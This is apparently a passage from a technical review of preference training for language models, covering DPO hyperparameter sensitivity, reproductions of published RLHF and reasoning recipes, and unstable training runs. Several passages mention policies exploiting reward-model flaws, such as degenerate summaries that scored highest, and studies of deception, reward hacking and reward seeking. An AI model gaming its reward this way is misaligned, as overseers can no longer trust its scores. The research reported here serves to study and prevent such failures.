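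The best settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes. Across the nine combinations tested on every model, the rankings were similar for the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models, and similar among the three larger models, but the correlations between the two groups were negative. Copying the best setting from one of the two small models to one of the larger three would therefore have been worse than picking at random. On a combined score for chat and fixed tests, the setting that was best at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst of the nine at 4 billion.

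Mahadik and colleagues saw a similar effect when they kept the SFT models but switched from one public preference dataset to another. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best of the nine settings on the first dataset was the worst on the second. So even without a reward model, β does not carry over from one setup to another, at least when the learning rate has to change with it.

The usual shortcut of choosing the run with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons also failed. The settings chosen this way averaged 0.62 for chat quality, on a scale where 0 is the best available setting and 1 the worst. The best learning rate depended on the goal too. At 4 billion parameters, it was 4 × 10⁻⁷ for chat and five times higher for fixed tests of knowledge and reasoning.

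Each setting had only one training run, so small differences in these rankings may be due to chance, but a gap of 295 points probably is not. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model changed abruptly within a narrow range of β, and that results near such a change depended more on the seed. A coarse grid of β values could miss a range that narrow.

DPO is not always this sensitive to hyperparameters. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found that changing the learning rate or β made only a modest difference when training a small model to recognise paraphrases. That task has one correct label per example, and the model had already learned it well during SFT, so training could go wrong in far fewer ways than in open-ended conversation.

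Some researchers have tried to make DPO more robust. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, argue that most users lack the resources for the grid searches behind published results, and that a method should be judged by how likely it is to do well without one. They propose dividing DPO's log-probabilities by answer length, and report that this makes results more stable across settings and shortens answers. Variants can also add sensitivity. According to *ξ-DPO* (2026), a method derived from SimPO inherits SimPO's starting values and remains very sensitive to them.

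### Unequal tuning

Papers usually tune the method they propose more carefully than the baselines. *InCo-DPO* (2025) calls tuning crucial for DPO and its variants, but it searches four learning rates for its own method and uses settings recommended in an earlier paper for the baseline. If scores had a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the best of four runs would beat a single run by about 2 points on average through luck alone, and any real effect of the learning rate would add to that.

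Giving every method identical settings is no fairer. Li used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ throughout, which isolates the effect of the loss function at that rate but may suit some losses much better than others. Researchers who set up each method separately tend to choose different values. For example, *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) used a batch size of 16 for DPO and 512 for GRPO, and its learning rate for DPO was twice that for GRPO.

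The methods being compared can also train on different data. In Li's experiments, SFT trained the model to imitate the dataset's correct solutions, while DPO trained it on pairs it had generated itself. SFT led DPO by 5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, but that result compares the data as well as the methods. In most comparisons of DPO with PPO, DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, while PPO generates hundreds of thousands of new ones.

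*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) has a better design. It ran extensive sweeps for GRPO, PPO and DPO on two combinations of model and dataset, recorded how much reward each run gained for a given KL divergence from the starting model, and repeated the comparison with five seeds. Because the methods are compared at equal divergence, one can't score higher just because its β let it move further from the starting model. The comparison still measures only reward, so it can't show whether people would prefer the answers.

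### When the simpler methods are enough

The strongest case for simplification is for removing the value model. Methods without one beat PPO in the study by Ahmadian and colleagues and again when Spangher and colleagues gave each algorithm 27 trials. The evidence in PPO's favor comes from experiments that compare it with DPO trained on fixed data. In those experiments, PPO differs from DPO both in having a value model and in learning from new answers. The new answers seem to matter more. DPO did about as well as GRPO when it received new preference comparisons during training, and in Li's experiments at 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO led DPO by 9 points without a value model.

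That inference combines results from different models and tasks. A direct test would train DPO on fixed and new comparisons, run reinforcement learning with and without a value model, and give each setup an equal hyperparameter search. Ahmadian and colleagues did not test DPO on new comparisons, and Spangher and colleagues did not test it on fixed ones.

For many academic projects, the ranking of the methods hardly matters. A group that wants to compare two preference datasets, or to study how preference training changes a model's answers, needs a method that works and that it has the compute to run several times. DPO meets that need if the group tunes it separately for each dataset. Otherwise, a dataset may look worse only because the settings suited the other one. A group that studies over-optimisation of a learned reward model, or how value models fail, has to keep those models in its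 pipeline, and DPO removes them.

DPO can be tuned without a full training run for every setting. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings after about 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.85 or more for the three smaller models, 0.76 at 8 billion parameters and 0.63 at 14 billion. A group could start nine runs, stop them all at that point and finish only the best one, which would take the compute of about 3.4 full runs instead of nine. This would have picked the best setting at 4 billion parameters, but at 14 billion it would be safer to finish the best two or three.

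## Attempts to reproduce published RLHF results

Groups that use a reward model and PPO usually start from another team's published recipe. Independent attempts to reproduce published results test whether the recipe is described completely enough to follow. Two of the most thorough reproductions rebuilt early OpenAI projects whose code is public. Later attempts have had to work from reports that leave out data, code or both.

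### OpenAI's 2019 code

In 2019, OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 to continue a passage in a particular style, for example with positive sentiment or more physical description. The reward came from a model trained on human judgements, only about 5,000 of them for the descriptive style. Huang, Liu and von Werra (2023), in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the project using the software library PyTorch instead of the original's TensorFlow. They tried to match OpenAI's learning curves, which is stricter than matching a final score because errors that cancel out by the end can still show up earlier in training.

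"The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO" describes an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's 2019 RLHF results. The team first had to get the original code running, and it worked only on a machine with eight 32-gigabyte V100 GPUs, which a single cloud provider rented out for $31 an hour. Part of OpenAI's dataset had disappeared or become corrupted, so the team substituted similar public text.

On the style tasks, the old and new programs produced nearly identical curves. This depended on details such as the sampling temperature, which OpenAI's code applies both when generating answers and when computing token probabilities for training. Without the second step, PPO would use probabilities from a slightly different model than the one that generated the answers. When Huang, Liu and von Werra omitted that step in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated.

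The two libraries also compute some quantities differently. For the same nine rewards, TensorFlow gives a variance of 0.0667 and PyTorch gives 0.0750, because PyTorch divides by one less than the number of values. With thousands of values the difference is very small, but it still keeps the two programs' results from matching exactly, which makes real errors harder to spot.

The optimiser made a much larger difference. Both libraries offer Adam, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size plus a small stability constant δ that prevents division by nearly zero. They add δ at different points in the calculation. With Adam's usual settings and a learning rate α, the first update moves a parameter with gradient *g* by

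$$\text{PyTorch: }\ \alpha\,\frac{g}{|g|+\delta}\qquad\qquad\text{TensorFlow: }\ \alpha\,\frac{g}{|g|+31.6\,\delta}.$$

If *g* and δ are both 10⁻⁵, PyTorch moves the parameter by half the learning rate and TensorFlow by only 3% of it. The gap closes over the first few thousand updates, but by then the policy may have changed a lot.

To measure the effect, Huang, Liu and von Werra recorded the prompts, answers and rewards from OpenAI's program and trained on that same data with each version of Adam. These were the results after two epochs.

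| | OpenAI's TensorFlow code | PyTorch's Adam | PyTorch with a TensorFlow-style Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of probability ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.0% | 0.52% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Approximate KL divergence from the previous policy | 0.00037 | 0.0024 | 0.00037 |

A hyperparameter table would not reveal the problem, since both programs use "Adam" with the same learning rate and constant. A test on a small model could also miss it. The smallest GPT-2 performed about equally well with either version of Adam, but the largest had sharp spikes in KL divergence with PyTorch's version, reaching 17.5 in one seed when the target was 6.

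The 2019 project also included summarisation, but the team left it out because training was slow and brittle. A run took almost four days and cost nearly $3,000. The reward rose as expected, but the policy overfitted and did not show the copying behaviour OpenAI had described. A matching reward curve would therefore not have been enough to show that the result had been reproduced.

### OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project

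OpenAI returned to summarisation in 2020, this time with Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) reports that the resulting models wrote better summaries than models ten times larger that had only supervised training. Huang and colleagues chose this project for their 2024 reproduction because summaries are short, which makes training faster, and because a bad summary usually has recognisable faults, such as an invented fact.

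They used Pythia, a family of open models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At each size they ran SFT, reward modelling and PPO with four random seeds. They used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ at every stage, whereas OpenAI had searched for the best rate at each one. They had to change some of OpenAI's other settings. For example, they raised the limit of 48 tokens per summary to 53 because Pythia splits text into tokens differently.

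The reward models improved with size.

| Reward model | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on human choices between Reddit summaries | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy on news summaries, which were not in the training data | 62.7% | 66.5% | 68.6% |
| Agreement with GPT-3.5 | about 40% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

Accuracy on Reddit summaries varied by less than half a point between seeds, so random variation in training does not explain the differences between model sizes. The choice of test data mattered far more. OpenAI had collected the human judgements in batches, and the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy ranged from 50.8% on one batch, close to chance, to 77.1% on another. A group that checked its reward model on a single batch could easily conclude that its code was broken or that its model was better than OpenAI's.

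GPT-3.5 then compared the PPO models' summaries with human-written ones, and chose those of the best 6.9-billion-parameter model nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models also beat a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. These results reproduce the trend OpenAI reported, in which larger models do better at every stage, but they can't confirm OpenAI's exact figures because the starting models and the judge were different.

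Two runs at 1 billion parameters failed badly. Their KL divergence from the SFT model reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. One policy had learned to run whole sentences together without spaces. Yet both runs had higher rewards than the others, even after the KL penalty, so a group that chose its final model by reward would have picked one of them. At β = 0.05, the penalty for a divergence of 85 is 4.25 points, so the reward model must have scored these summaries far too high.

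Two failures in four runs are compatible with a true failure rate from 7% to 93%. The cause is also hard to identify, because the seed changed at every stage. The failed runs may have had poor reward models, or PPO may have happened to exploit a flaw that all the 1-billion-parameter reward models share.

Huang and colleagues also ran PPO with and without reward whitening, which rescales rewards within each batch. GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries produced with whitening less often, but they were also shorter. Among summaries of similar relative length, the two versions did about equally well. Whitening therefore seems to have mainly changed the length, though the overall win rate alone would have made it look harmful. PPO also produced longer summaries than SFT, but it still did better when the comparison accounted for length.

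A last experiment tested the reward that DPO implies for each answer, which is β times its log ratio. The researchers trained DPO models on the same comparisons as the reward models, in the same order and with the same learning rate. At all three sizes and with all four seeds, the implied reward predicted human choices less accurately than the ordinary reward model did. They suspect one reason is that DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens drastically to express a large gap in reward, whereas a reward model can do it mainly through its last layer. However, they tried only one DPO setting, and Mahadik and colleagues found that DPO can depend heavily on the learning rate and β, so tuning might close some of the gap in accuracy.

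### Padding tokens and unfinished summaries

The choice of padding token, one of the details that Huang and colleagues list, shows how an omission can spread from one stage to the next. If the code pads a 30-token summary to 53 tokens with the end-of-text token, SFT ignores the last 23 tokens, including the one that marks the real end, so the model does not learn to stop.

The reward model has a related problem. Its code finds the end of a summary by looking for the first padding token and stepping back one place. This leads to the end-of-text token when the two tokens are separate, but when they are the same, the first "padding" token is the end-of-text token itself, so stepping back leads to the last word. The reward model then learns to score summaries at that word, before the end-of-text token, so it can't reward a proper ending.

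The second detail is the fixed score of −1 for unfinished summaries, which have no end-of-text token for the reward model to score. The reward model's outputs at other tokens are meaningless. In one example they ranged from about −7 to 0.24, while the score at the end-of-text token was 0.65. OpenAI's paper left open how to score unfinished summaries. Huang and colleagues suspected that the 2020 project had used a fixed −1, because summaries from OpenAI's released model always ended within the limit and the 2019 project had given −1 in a similar case.

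The two errors make each other worse. If SFT has not taught the model to stop, almost every summary is unfinished and receives a reward of −1, so little except the KL penalty distinguishes good summaries from bad ones during PPO. A researcher who saw the flat reward might try other learning rates, but none would help.

A score of −1 can also be higher than the score of a finished summary, as in the earlier hypothetical case. For one Reddit post, the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model assigned −3.4 to a finished summary by an SFT model.

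In both reproductions, unreported implementation details could change the result. The researchers measured the effect of only a few of the 25 details listed, so some may not be essential. Once the details were right, a single learning rate was enough to reproduce the trend across three model sizes and three stages. That is encouraging for groups that lack the computing power for a hyperparameter search, since reading code and checking token sequences takes time but hardly any computation. The evidence is weaker for the smallest models, where half the runs failed.

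### DeepSeek's recipe for reasoning

Newer recipes are harder to check because the original code may not be available. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning had raised Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, to 47% on AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics competition. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tried to match that score with the same base model, but their first run, using plain GRPO, reached only 30%. The reward came from a program that checked the final answer, so a learned reward model did not cause the gap.

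Researchers trying to reproduce DeepSeek's results found that its report left out training details they needed. They looked for signs of trouble in their own runs, designed a remedy for each problem, and added the remedies one after another.

| Change, on top of those above it | What it does | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30% |
| Overlong filtering | Ignores answers that hit the length limit, instead of counting them as wrong | 36% |
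| Higher upper clipping limit | Raises ε from 0.20 to 0.28 for tokens that are becoming likelier | 38% |
| Soft length penalty | Subtracts up to one point as an answer approaches the limit | 41% |
| Token-level loss | Gives every token equal weight, instead of every answer | 42% |
| Dynamic sampling | Replaces prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong | 50% |

They raised the upper clipping limit because the policy quickly became too predictable, giving nearly identical answers to some prompts. At ε = 0.2, PPO and GRPO stop increasing the probability of a 1% token once it reaches 1.2%, while a 90% token can rise to 100%. The limit therefore mainly held back unlikely tokens that might have led to new solutions. With the higher limit, the answers stayed more varied.

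Dynamic sampling continues to draw samples until every prompt in the batch has both correct and incorrect answers. When all the answers to a prompt get the same reward, GRPO's advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. As the policy improves, it answers more prompts correctly every time, so without dynamic sampling the useful part of each batch shrinks.

The final score of 50% exceeded DeepSeek's in half as many training steps. This result shows that the changes work together, but not that DeepSeek made the same ones. The team compiled its own dataset of 17,000 problems, so some of the original 17-point shortfall may have come from the data rather than the algorithm.

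The table is also weak evidence about individual changes. Yu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question, so sampling alone gives a standard error of up to 1.6 points, and they don't report repeated training runs. The step from 41% to 42% could easily be due to chance. The 8-point gain from dynamic sampling is much more convincing, although it might have been smaller if they had added it first.

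*DAPO* and the summarisation project show why such details are hard to guess. Both projects needed a rule for scoring unfinished answers. A fixed penalty was sensible for 53-token summaries, but for mathematical reasoning of up to 20,480 tokens, the default penalty punished sound arguments merely for being long, and removing it raised the score by 6 points. Yu and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty, because a model that learns long reasoning has to move far from its starting point. That was reasonable in their setting, but with a learned reward model it would remove the main protection against over-optimisation.

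They released their code and data as well as their settings, and the settings alone could mislead a reader about the number of updates per batch. The paper gives both the prompt batch size and the mini-batch size as 512, but the former is in prompts, each with 16 answers, and the latter is in answers, so each batch gets 16 updates. The paper explains this, but if a reader missed it and made only one update per batch, clipping would also have had no effect.

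The team warns that small changes in data or hyperparameters can grow during training and produce very different outcomes. This is their impression from many runs, which they did not test in a controlled experiment.

### Open-R1

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and software, set out to rebuild DeepSeek's whole process in public. In its launch post, *Open-R1*, the company noted that DeepSeek had released the model's weights but had not released some of what was needed to train it, including the datasets and training code.

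According to SourcePulse's *open-r1 by huggingface*, the project planned to collect training data from R1's answers, reproduce the reinforcement learning, and finally go through all the stages from a base model. It has released datasets, including 220,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems.

Using R1's answers is a practical way around the missing SFT data, but a student model trained on them may perform well because it imitates a finished reasoning model. Its success would show that R1's answers are good training data, but would be weak evidence that DeepSeek's reinforcement learning could have produced R1. The second part of the plan tests that claim directly, and it requires new problems to train the model on as well as working code.

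When Hugging Face launched *Open R1*, it said in a comment on the launch post that it was introducing a project and did not yet claim to have reproduced R1. The code repository is labeled "work in progress", so it would be wrong to count the project as either a successful or a failed reproduction. It has still made useful parts available to others.

Researchers sometimes fill smaller gaps in a paper by asking about them. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists settings for reproducing published methods, including GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes a single probability ratio for the whole answer. It cites the GSPO paper for the clipping limits, 0.0003 and 0.0004, and a GitHub comment for the KL coefficient, which is zero. With the common clipping limit of 0.2, GSPO would clip almost nothing.

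### OpenAI's beneficial trait training

A reproduction from December 2026 had even less to work with. Earlier that year, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues) had described an experiment at OpenAI on traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested these traits, each with criteria for a good answer, and the reward depended on those criteria. The experiment used no reward model trained on human comparisons, and a simple program could not check most of the criteria.

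The researchers made these conversations 5% of an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning run and compared the result with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. On held-out conversations of the same kind, the score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The model also did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of deception, reward hacking, health advice and similar topics, and 30 of these improvements were statistically significant. The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points.

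Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce the main results without knowing the details of OpenAI's training data or environments (the tasks and graders that supply the rewards). They generated their own conversations and used public tasks with checkable answers, such as medical exam questions, in place of OpenAI's ordinary training. They ran GRPO for 100 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 prompts per step, or about 51,000 answers in all. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

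The training worked on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The trained model improved on the traits in new domains and on other alignment benchmarks, and it was more resistant to prompts that asked it to play a harmful character. The results were much weaker on other models, including Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small.

Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic data may not have been good enough to improve these models, and that newer models may have had less room to improve. Both explanations are plausible, but the settings may also not have suited the other models, since every run used a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵ and earlier experiments found that the best rate can change with the model. GPT-OSS-20B may also respond more like the model in the original study because OpenAI made both.

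The shared code worked on one model, so a serious bug in it is less likely. Poor reward criteria are harder to rule out. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept their conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten evaluations they checked. A reproduction with realistic conversations but poor criteria could fail in the same way.

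### Interpreting a failed reproduction

A reproduction tests the original claim together with the new team's code, data and settings. If it fails, the problem may lie in any of these, and the failure is stronger evidence against the claim when the team is more likely to have got everything else right.

Suppose a reader is 80% confident in a published result, and a reproduction would have a 5% chance of appearing to succeed if the result were false. If the paper leaves out training details, a reproduction of a true result might have only a 50% chance of success, and a failure should lower the reader's confidence to 68%. With complete code and data, the chance of reproducing a true result might be 95%, and a failure should lower the reader's confidence to 17%. A company that withholds details therefore makes its claims harder to refute.

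In this example, a successful reproduction is more informative than a failed one. Even with the incomplete recipe, a success would raise the reader's confidence from 80% to about 98%. After one failure, a second would lower the reader's confidence to 53% if the teams guessed the missing details independently, but it would have almost no effect if every team used the same default from a popular library.

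A failed reproduction is also harder to interpret when it uses a different model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI on whether models come to care about pleasing whatever grades them during reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The effect did not appear in Olmo 3, a thoroughly documented open model with public checkpoints from before and after that training. Olmo 3 may lack the tendency, perhaps because its training was different, or the new version of the test may have been unable to detect it. Running the same code on a model known to show the effect would help decide between these explanations. As it stands, the result is evidence about Olmo 3 and only indirectly about the original finding.

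Researchers can narrow down the cause of a failed reproduction by testing parts of the pipeline separately. Huang, Liu and von Werra fed recorded data from the original program into their own and compared the first few updates, which ruled out differences in data and randomness and revealed a difference in the optimiser. This method requires the original code, or at least its logs. When only the trained models are public, a group can substitute them for its own, one stage at a time. Huang and colleagues released the SFT, reward and PPO models for every size and seed, 36 in all. If another group's PPO code works with one of these reward models but not with its own, the fault is probably in its reward model or the way it scales the scores. If PPO fails with both, the first things to check are the PPO code and settings.

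When neither code nor models are available, the best check is to reproduce an open result of the same kind before attempting the closed one. A group studying a company's PPO recipe could first run its own code on the Reddit summaries, with two or more seeds, and see whether its win rates are close to the published ones. This uses part of the budget, but without it a later failure would be very hard to interpret.

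## Reports of unstable and failed training runs

Researchers seldom publish their failed runs, but a few teams have described theirs in some detail. Their accounts show how a bad setting or a bug looks to a researcher who has a handful of training curves, some sample answers and several possible explanations.

### A reversed sign at OpenAI

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues describe a bug in the OpenAI project that trained GPT-2 to continue passages with positive sentiment. A rewrite of the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy earned the most for the text that people liked least. A reversed reward usually leads to gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the policy went on writing natural language. (A program that negates the whole penalised reward pays the policy for drifting. A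 second reversal of the penalty alone would cancel that, which is probably what happened.)

The contractors were told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. The model therefore learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

The usual curves would probably have looked normal, because the program was maximising the number it received and the penalty was limiting the drift. Reading a few answers would have revealed the problem at once. The project collected labels during training, so the contractors were apparently reading the answers, but they couldn't stop the run. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting every labeller stop a run, as Toyota lets its workers halt an assembly line by pulling a cord.

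Collecting labels during training also made ordinary bugs hard to find. Labelling, reward-model training and reinforcement learning all ran together, so a bug in any of them broke the whole run. Often the team could debug a job only by running one part alone. They recommended working in batches instead, by collecting labels, training the reward model and freezing it before training the policy. InstructGPT later followed that order. Separate stages mean more settings, but let researchers test one part at a time.

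### PPO runs that collapsed

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, studied the abilities that models lose during RLHF and used PPO only as one of several methods for comparison. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the TRL library and took the usual precautions, including supervised training on the preferred answers and a KL penalty, but runs still failed. The model would suddenly refuse to answer or break off in mid-sentence, answers became shorter on average, and the reward dropped. In the collapse that Zheng and colleagues studied, answers became longer and the reward kept rising, so either measure can rise or fall when a run fails.

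A grid search helped somewhat. A learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and two passes over each batch worked best. Batch sizes of 128 and 2,048 were both unstable, so the team settled on 512. The failure at 2,048 is surprising because Lambert recommends larger batches as one of the easiest ways to stabilize training in *Lecture 4* of a course on RLHF.

Lowering the KL coefficient β from 0.3 to 0.05 raised the reward, as theory predicts. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached the predicted reward and finished worse than at 0.05. The team saw this pattern across more than 20 runs. The lowest value at which this setup stayed stable was 0.05, but a reader who saw only the final rewards might mistake it for the best trade-off between reward and drift.

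Lin and colleagues found in the logs that the value model's loss rose sharply just before or at the same time as each collapse. They tried a higher learning rate for the value model, then a lower one, then one that changed every ten batches, but none helped much. In the end they saved the model at every iteration. When a run collapsed, they went back three iterations, started a new value model, trained it alone for one iteration and then resumed PPO. Training usually collapsed again after 10 to 20 iterations, but by then the reward was much higher than before.

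Someone who used the same learning rate, batch size and β would not get the same model, because the result also depended on the restarts. The improvement may not have come from the new value model. A restart also samples new answers, so a second attempt from a good checkpoint might have gone further even with the old value model. Restarting twice from the same checkpoint, once with each value model, would have separated the two explanations.

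Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, normalised the reward model's scores by a running mean and standard deviation, much as PPO-max does. This had worked elsewhere, but their training often diverged without warning. Normalising the advantages within each batch worked much better until the reward stopped rising. The gradient then stayed the same size but became chaotic, and the model slowly deteriorated. This is the late amplification of noise expected from the algebra, and they advise stopping early or lowering the learning rate when it starts.

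They also found faults in their reward model that no PPO setting could fix. The first version had learned from answers by ChatGPT, Llama and other models, and it agreed with human judges on only 56% of pairs written by their own model. A later version, tested on summaries, chose the better summary 72% of the time when it was longer and 34% of the time when it was shorter. A group could spend weeks tuning PPO when the problem was in the reward model.

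### Choosing prompts for Rufus-Air

A poor choice of prompts can do as much harm as a poor learning rate. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage Amazon recipe that ends with RLHF. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that each layer contains many small networks and a router sends each token to a few of them. It has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion for each token. The RLHF stage used GRPO with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model, and the team considered prompts from three public preference datasets.

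| Dataset | Pairs before and after filtering | Average score, chosen and rejected answers | Average length of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 84,402 → 53,502 | 17.06 and 12.08 | 1,055 tokens |
| HelpSteer3 | 38,459 → 29,506 | 9.60 and 2.95 | 439 tokens |
| HH-RLHF | 112,052 → 75,815 | −4.23 and −8.41 | 79 tokens |

Training on all the HH-RLHF prompts noticeably damaged other abilities, especially coding and instruction following. With HelpSteer3, which has more varied tasks, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts with complicated constraints or tool use were unsuitable because the reward model's scores did not reliably reflect whether an answer met the requirements. The team kept the 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts that remained after filtering out those with missing, empty or degenerate answers.

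The reward model separated chosen from rejected answers most widely on HelpSteer3, by 6.65 points, so a group that picked its dataset by this gap would have picked one that trained badly. This fits Razin and colleagues' argument that what matters is how the reward model scores the policy's own answers. The filter's effect is harder to explain, because it removed about a third of HH-RLHF for faults in the stored answers, but training used only the prompts. Perhaps prompts with faulty answers tend to be faulty themselves.

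With the filtered prompts, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The instruction-following and mathematics benchmarks monitored during the stage moved by at most 1.3 points, but no coding benchmark was monitored. Chang and colleagues give no figures for the prompt sets they rejected, so readers can't tell how much damage those sets did or whether it exceeded the variation between seeds.

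The reward includes a length penalty that would be easy to copy wrongly, because it lowers the score of an overlong answer only if the score is positive. Adding a constant to every score would not otherwise affect GRPO, but here it would change which overlong answers are penalized, so another reward model could need a threshold other than zero.

A rare paired test comes from an earlier stage of the same recipe, which trained the model to search the web. The team ran GRPO with and without dividing advantages by their standard deviation and changed nothing else. The version without the division scored higher at every matched evaluation, rising from 55.8 to 64.8 on held-out questions, while the version with it rose from 49.7 to 58.7. A language model graded the answers, and the team attributes the gap to the division magnifying small errors in the grades. This is only one pair of runs, but it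 is consistent with the earlier concern about near-ties.

### One author's catalogue of failures

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the most detailed list of failures. The book records one author's experience with RLVR on one or a few GPUs at a time, using two machines with eight GPUs each. The rewards came from programs and fixed metrics, and none of the runs used human preference data. The book's table of safe ranges and its list of failures together give the following advice.

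| Setting | Range that Verma considers safe | Failure outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, 14-billion-parameter model | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | At 10⁻⁵, small models start giving near-identical answers by about step 30 |
| Clipping range, GRPO | 0.2 below, 0.28 above | With equal limits, the same loss of variety |
| Clipping range, GSPO | About 0.0003 | At 0.2, numerical errors from the first step |
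| β | At least 0.001 | Reward rises while test scores fall, after 100 to 300 steps |
| Learning rate schedule | Cosine decay for long runs | With a constant rate, sudden collapse at peak performance |
| GPU memory reserved for generation | 60% when training shares the GPU | At 80%, the program runs out of memory |

Some of these entries agree with other evidence. The learning rates are close to those that Zheng and colleagues used for PPO, and the higher upper clipping limit comes from *DAPO*. Other entries need more caution. With a clipping limit of 0.2, GSPO should clip almost nothing, so the numerical errors probably had a second cause that clipping would have hidden. The minimum β contradicts *DAPO*, which dropped the KL penalty. It is also not a useful guide for RLHF, where Zheng and colleagues used 0.05 to prevent collapse.

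Verma also reports errors in evaluation. A search agent's best scores of 66.7% and 41.7% came from about 36 questions. On 500 questions from TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the agent scored 44.0%. With 36 questions, the standard error is about 8 points, and choosing the best of many checkpoints biases the score upward. Any "safe range" based on tests that small could be partly due to luck.

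### When two programs disagree about one model

Most modern pipelines use one program to generate answers and another to train on them, because each job needs different optimisations. Both programs load the same weights but assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This happens because computers round after every addition, so the total depends slightly on the order in which numbers are added. That order varies with the program and with how many answers it processes together.

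This matters because PPO and GRPO weight each token by a probability ratio. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates that ratio into two parts. If $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ is the probability in the generating program and $\pi_{\text{train}}$ the probability in the training program, the full weight for a token is

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{gen}}^{\text{old}}}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{old}}}}_{\text{update ratio}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{old}}}{\pi_{\text{gen}}^{\text{old}}}}_{\text{mismatch ratio}}.$$

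If the generator gave "mentor" a probability of 0.12 and the trainer gives it 0.10, the mismatch ratio is 0.83. Code that recomputes the old probability in the trainer leaves this factor out, so it starts from a ratio of 1 and gives the word too much weight.

Errors of that size might average out, but some are far larger. *LongCat-Next* (2026) traces collapses to one or a few tokens in an answer. The generator could give such a token a probability above 0.4 and the trainer only 0.01, while their probabilities for other tokens in the answer differed by about 0.001. Without the mismatch ratio, the bad token gets forty times too much weight. Long answers are more likely to contain such a token. If one token in 100,000 were this bad, a 53-token summary would contain one about 0.05% of the time and a 20,000-token solution about 18% of the time.

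*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests whether the mismatch alone can ruin a run. It compares two runs that differed only in the generator. One used vLLM, a common choice, and the other used VeXact, which the researchers built to match the trainer's probabilities exactly. Both runs trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics problems with checkable answers, using REINFORCE with a single update per batch. With vLLM, the training reward climbed to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 after step 280. With VeXact, it reached 0.753. The final rewards on a held-out competition were 0.067 with vLLM and 0.534 with VeXact.

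The VeXact team then tried GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With VeXact, the training reward stayed at about 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed probabilities, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and was near zero after step 1,665. Using vLLM's own probabilities in the ratio restores the missing factor, but the reward in that run also declined to about 0.4. The team suggests that updates improved the model as the trainer computes it, but not always as the generator runs it. In a small check over the first ten training steps, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction for their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

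The failure was also hard to see because, in the run with recomputed probabilities, the estimated KL divergence between the new and old policies stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. A researcher watching that curve might have blamed the learning rate.

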